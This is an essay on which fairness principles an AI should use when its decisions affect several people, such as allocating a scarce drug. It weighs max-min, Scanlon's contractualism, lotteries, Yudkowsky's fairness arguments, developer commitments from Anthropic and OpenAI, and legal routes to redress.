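Under max-min, the principle behind the training method for chatbots that serve several groups, the AI picks the option whose worst-off person fares best. If the others only face a month in bed, Hana would be the worst off without the drug, so she gets it however many of them there are. If all six would otherwise die, someone dies either way and the options tie. A common refinement breaks the tie by comparing the next-worst-off person under each option, which favours saving the five.

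Max-min protects Hana, but it can impose large losses on others for a small gain to her. Suppose the drug would give her only one more day, while the five would go blind without it. She is still the worst off, so the AI would give her the drug and let the five lose their sight. Rawls, who made this kind of priority famous, meant it for a society's basic institutions, not for every decision in a hospital. A milder version seems more plausible. Gabriel argues that where norms of justice apply to an AI system, its designers must give particular attention to how it affects the worst-off members of society, which still allows them to consider everybody else.

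### Principles nobody could reasonably reject

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, from his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*, gives each person a kind of veto but restricts when she can use it. An act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. To find out whether someone could reasonably reject a principle, we ask how much she would lose under it and compare her complaint with those that others would have under the alternatives, taking each complaint separately rather than adding them up.

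Hana's complaint about dying is much stronger than anyone's complaint about a month in bed. If we decide after she falls ill, she gets the drug even if 100,000 people want it. But if she would gain only a day and the others would go blind, each of their complaints is stronger than hers, so they get it. Contractualism avoids the worst result of max-min because the strength of a complaint depends on how much a person stands to lose as well as how badly off they are.

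Equal complaints are more difficult. If each of the six would die without help, Hana's complaint is as strong as that of any one of the five. Scanlon thinks the AI should save the five, because otherwise the second of them could object that her presence made no difference to the decision. Critics say this implicitly adds complaints together, since the second person's complaint makes a difference only when combined with someone else's.

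Another option is a lottery. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* draws on the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength, and recommends adding some randomness to decisions by algorithms. The AI could roll a die with one number for each patient. If Hana's number came up, she would get all the doses, and otherwise the five would get one each. Hana would have a one in six chance of living, but the expected number of survivors would fall from 5 to about 4.3. If the AI instead tossed a coin between Hana and the five, it would fall to 3. It is hard to say whether giving Hana a chance justifies the expected loss of life, but a lottery would at least offer her that chance and not only an explanation of why she has to die.

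The verdict can also depend on whether we judge before or after we know who will lose. Suppose a town of a million people must decide which of two medicines its hospital will stock. One resident will get Hana's disease, and 100,000 will get the milder illness. Stocking Hana's drug gives each resident a one-in-a-million chance that it will save her life. Stocking the other medicine gives each a one-in-ten chance of avoiding a month in bed. Most people would sensibly choose the second, since they take a risk of about one in a million on any long drive. Nobody has a strong complaint against that choice before anyone is ill, but Hana has one once she gets the disease.

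Neither way of judging works on its own. If we judged only afterwards, we would have to forbid almost every useful activity that will eventually kill someone, including driving. If we judged only beforehand, we would have to approve a lottery in which the town kills a healthy resident to save five others with her organs, because the lottery might raise everyone's chance of survival.

AI makes the choice between them more pressing. If it can predict from the residents' genes that Hana is the one who will get the disease, she faces certain death instead of a tiny risk, and she can reject the policy before anyone falls ill. As AI gets better at prediction, fewer of the people who lose will have accepted a risk without knowing they would be the ones harmed.

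### The candy bar

In 2001, Yudkowsky made an argument about people who demand more than their share. Two children are arguing over a candy bar. The boy wants all of it, and the girl wants them to have half each. Splitting the difference would give him three quarters, but Yudkowsky says this is unfair, because half each was already the fair answer. It would also reward greed, since the girl would have received half if she had demanded the whole bar too.

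This is why he thinks if 5% of people each claim the entire Solar System, they can't overturn an even split that the other 95% call fair. People might compromise on other questions, but he leaves the most basic level of fairness to a majority vote.

A majority vote can't make the split fair, though. If 95% of people thought it fair to give everyone in a small religion half a share, they would win the vote and still be wrong. A better reason to reject the claims to the Solar System is that each claimant wants everyone else to have nothing, and their complaint about that is far stronger than his complaint about an equal share. The claimants can't support one another either, since each wants all of it for himself. The even split would therefore pass Scanlon's test even if 95% of people each demanded the Solar System and only 5% wanted to share it.

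A minority that wants more than an equal share may also be right. *The Bedrock of Fairness* (Yudkowsky, 2008) is a dialogue about three people who find a pie in a forest. One wants equal shares, one wants half the pie, and one wants a solution they can all agree on. In the comments, Yudkowsky said he was addressing people who ask "Friendly to who?" One reader asked whether it would be fair to give everyone the same amount of insulin. Diabetics are a minority who want nearly all of it, and they should have it. Another reader asked what the three should do if they had all been poisoned and the only antidote was a whole pie, in which case equal shares would kill all three.

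Yudkowsky could reply that at least 95% of people would agree about the insulin too. He was relying on a sense of fairness that he thought nearly all humans share, and people's present opinions might not reflect it. That is a reasonable defence, but it means that agreement is only evidence of fairness and doesn't make a division fair. A later comment, *The pie example appears to treat “fair” as a 1-place word*, denies that there is one objective concept of fairness. Its author thinks that Yancy means splitting a windfall equally by weight, while Zaire means equally by desire. Even if this is right, an AI that divides the pie has to use one of these rules, and whoever gets less can ask it to justify the choice.

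### Fairness in alignment research

Gabriel wants designers to look for principles that people with different values could all accept, even if for different reasons. A Muslim, a Confucian and an atheist, for example, might each have their own grounds for a rule against torture. Rawls called this kind of agreement an "overlapping consensus". Gabriel doesn't think designers should look for the true moral theory instead. Even if they found it, they probably couldn't convince everyone with evidence and argument, so an AI built on it would impose their values on people who reasonably disagree. He warns that with powerful technologies, this could lead to domination.

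Human rights are one candidate, since they have support in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. But Gabriel sees a trade-off, because rights not to suffer violence are widely accepted but give an AI no guidance in many situations, while rights to goods such as health care would give it more guidance but have less support. Even a right to health care wouldn't settle the choice between Hana and the five, because all six would have it.

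General agreement can also hide disputes. Gabriel cites a study of 84 AI ethics documents that converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but differed substantially on what these principles meant and whom they applied to. Companies had written the largest share of the documents, and few came from Africa, Central Asia, or South and Central America.

Gabriel also considers asking what principles people would choose behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. He and colleagues later tested this in a game in which an AI assistant could help either the worst-placed member of a group or whoever would raise the group's total most. People who didn't know their own position were more likely to choose the assistant that helped the worst-placed member. The stakes were small, so the result is weak evidence of how people would choose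 between lives.

Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue in *A Matter of Principle?* that it is not enough for an AI to follow its user's intentions or to be helpful, honest and harmless, because these standards give too little guidance when the AI affects several parties. For example, if a man asks a hospital's AI to move his mother up the waiting list, helping him may harm the stranger she overtakes. Gabriel and Keeling propose aligning AI with principles that come from fair processes and that developers can justify publicly. On their account, an AI that did exactly what its user wanted would still be misaligned if it treated somebody else's claim unfairly.

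Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, which is about whether an AI achieves its operator's goals, from social alignment, which is about its effects on other people. A navigation app that sends drivers through a quiet street may be perfectly aligned with the drivers but badly aligned with the children who play there. The residents never agreed to the app's terms and can't change its settings. Korinek and Balwit think that, in addition to better engineering, governments must enforce existing norms on the people who develop and operate AI, and someone must design new norms for the AI systems themselves.

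People may fail to agree on any principles, but *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that this is less of a worry than it seems, because there is reason to hope that people will negotiate to avoid at least the worst outcomes. It adds that an AI with power over others needs standards that are legitimate as well as fair. So even if the hospital's rule is fair, the patients can still ask who gave the AI the authority to apply it.

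A hospital's AI can't gather everyone affected to negotiate every time a drug runs short. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) suggests that AIs use quicker methods to approximate what people would agree to, chosen to suit the time and resources available. It treats mutual benefit as the aim of the agreement, which could favour people with more to offer if an AI worked out what they would actually accept in a bargain. Chen could hold out for a larger share of the gains from AI because Ana, whose job AI can do, has little to bargain with. Scanlon's test is whether she could reasonably reject such a deal, even if she had to sign it.

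### Complaint and displeasure

Scanlon's test also helps separate a justified complaint from displeasure at losing. A loser has a justified complaint if a feasible alternative would have spared her the loss without giving anyone else a complaint at least as strong as hers.

The town demolished Ben's house to widen a road and paid him half its value. It could have paid him in full by charging each commuter a few pounds more. Losing half the value of his home gives him a far stronger complaint than paying a few pounds would give any commuter, so the policy treated him unfairly. But if full payment would really have made up for his loss, his justified complaint is about how much he was paid, not about the town's decision to widen the road.

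Ben may be annoyed at losing a minute to the fast traffic setting, but the AI has not wronged him. With the old lights, every journey would have taken Ana eight minutes longer and Carla seven minutes longer, so each of them would have had a stronger complaint than he does.

Some people are unhappy because they have what Carlsmith calls "meddling preferences", which are preferences about choices that belong to other people. He imagines a group of kind, law-abiding people whose main wish is to make paperclips, which they store in their garages, and some of their neighbours disapprove. By ordinary liberal standards, he argues, the neighbours have no justified complaint unless the paperclip makers break the law or hurt somebody. Privacy does not give anyone the right to torture a child at home, and Carlsmith would say the same of torturing a digital mind on a home computer. But Elias's neighbours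 hurt no one when they stop praying, so he has no justified complaint either.

Carlsmith doesn't think we may ignore such people. To him, being nice includes giving some weight to what others want, even if we don't share their values, and helping them on their own terms when that requires little sacrifice. An AI could help Elias repair his church and find other believers without making anyone attend.

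Someone who loses under a justified decision may still be owed something. The philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the example of a hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks into a locked cabin, eats the owner's food and burns the furniture to keep warm. The hiker does nothing wrong, but he ought to pay for the furniture. Likewise, if the AI gives the drug to the five, the hospital should tell Hana honestly why, relieve her pain and try not to run short of the drug again. She would also have a new complaint if she found out the AI had ranked patients by wealth, even if a fair method would have led to the same result.

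### What developers promise

AI companies have made some written commitments to people who disagree with their systems. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to act, where feasible, in ways that a wide variety of people could reasonably accept, and to take objectors' views seriously. This is close to Scanlon's test. Anthropic adds that Claude doesn't have to please everyone or avoid taking positions.

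The constitution protects Claude's users more than it protects other people. Businesses that build products with Claude may restrict what it does, but they may not turn it against users' basic interests. Claude should also tell users when it can't help them, so that they can look elsewhere. When Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side but does not have to represent their interests. For example, if Claude negotiates a lease for a landlord, it should tell the tenant the truth about the flat but does not have to seek a lower rent for them.

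Anthropic also combines several of the principles from the hospital case. A few prohibitions are absolute, such as the one on helping people build weapons that could cause mass casualties. For most other requests, Claude should weigh possible harms against benefits and imagine everyone who might send the same message. It may give useful information to thousands of people even though one of them might misuse it. If one does, the victim is in much the same position as Hana in the town that stocked the other medicine.

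OpenAI said in the 2025 versions of its Model Spec that human safety and human rights are paramount, and that it would not let people use its models for purposes such as persecution, mass surveillance or large-scale manipulation. On disputed questions, its models should be objective by default and present the significant viewpoints fairly. OpenAI also says people should be able to learn the important rules behind its models' behaviour. But the models should not enforce law or morality, so if a man asks ChatGPT to help him cheat his business partner, it should refuse but won't necessarily warn the partner.

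These promises describe how the companies want their models to behave, but training doesn't guarantee that behavior. Neither document gives an injured person a procedure for claiming compensation.

### Appeal, exit and redress

Users can ask OpenAI or Anthropic to reconsider a suspended account, send feedback about an answer, or cancel their subscription and try another company's model. Switching works well for someone who finds a chatbot preachy, but it doesn't help the student who never heard about the Pell Grant, because she doesn't know she has a reason to leave. Compensation is also limited. OpenAI's standard terms for users outside Europe have capped its liability at $100 or what the user paid in the previous year, whichever is greater, though courts don't always enforce such limits.

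Other people, like Hana at the hospital or a job applicant screened by software, never chose the AI that affects them and can't simply leave it. They mostly depend on the law. Under European data protection rules, people can often ask for a human to review an important decision that a computer made alone, and can contest the result. In the United States, Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday after employers that used its software turned him down for more than 100 jobs. He claims its screening tools discriminate by age, race and disability, which Workday denies. In 2025 a judge allowed the age claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants over 40.

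A new European directive on product liability treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that come on to the market after 8 December 2026. People injured by a defective product will not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. They can claim for physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. But the directive does not cover purely financial losses, so it won't help a translator whose employer replaces her with an AI that works as it should.

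The law already compensates some people who never used the AI, but it doesn't always compensate those who lost the most. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The judge had ruled that the company could lawfully train its models on books it had bought, but not that it could build a library of pirated copies. An author whose book was in that library may receive a payment even if AI has never reduced her sales. If a company had bought the translator's books and trained a model on them, she would have no claim under that ruling, even if the model had ended her career.
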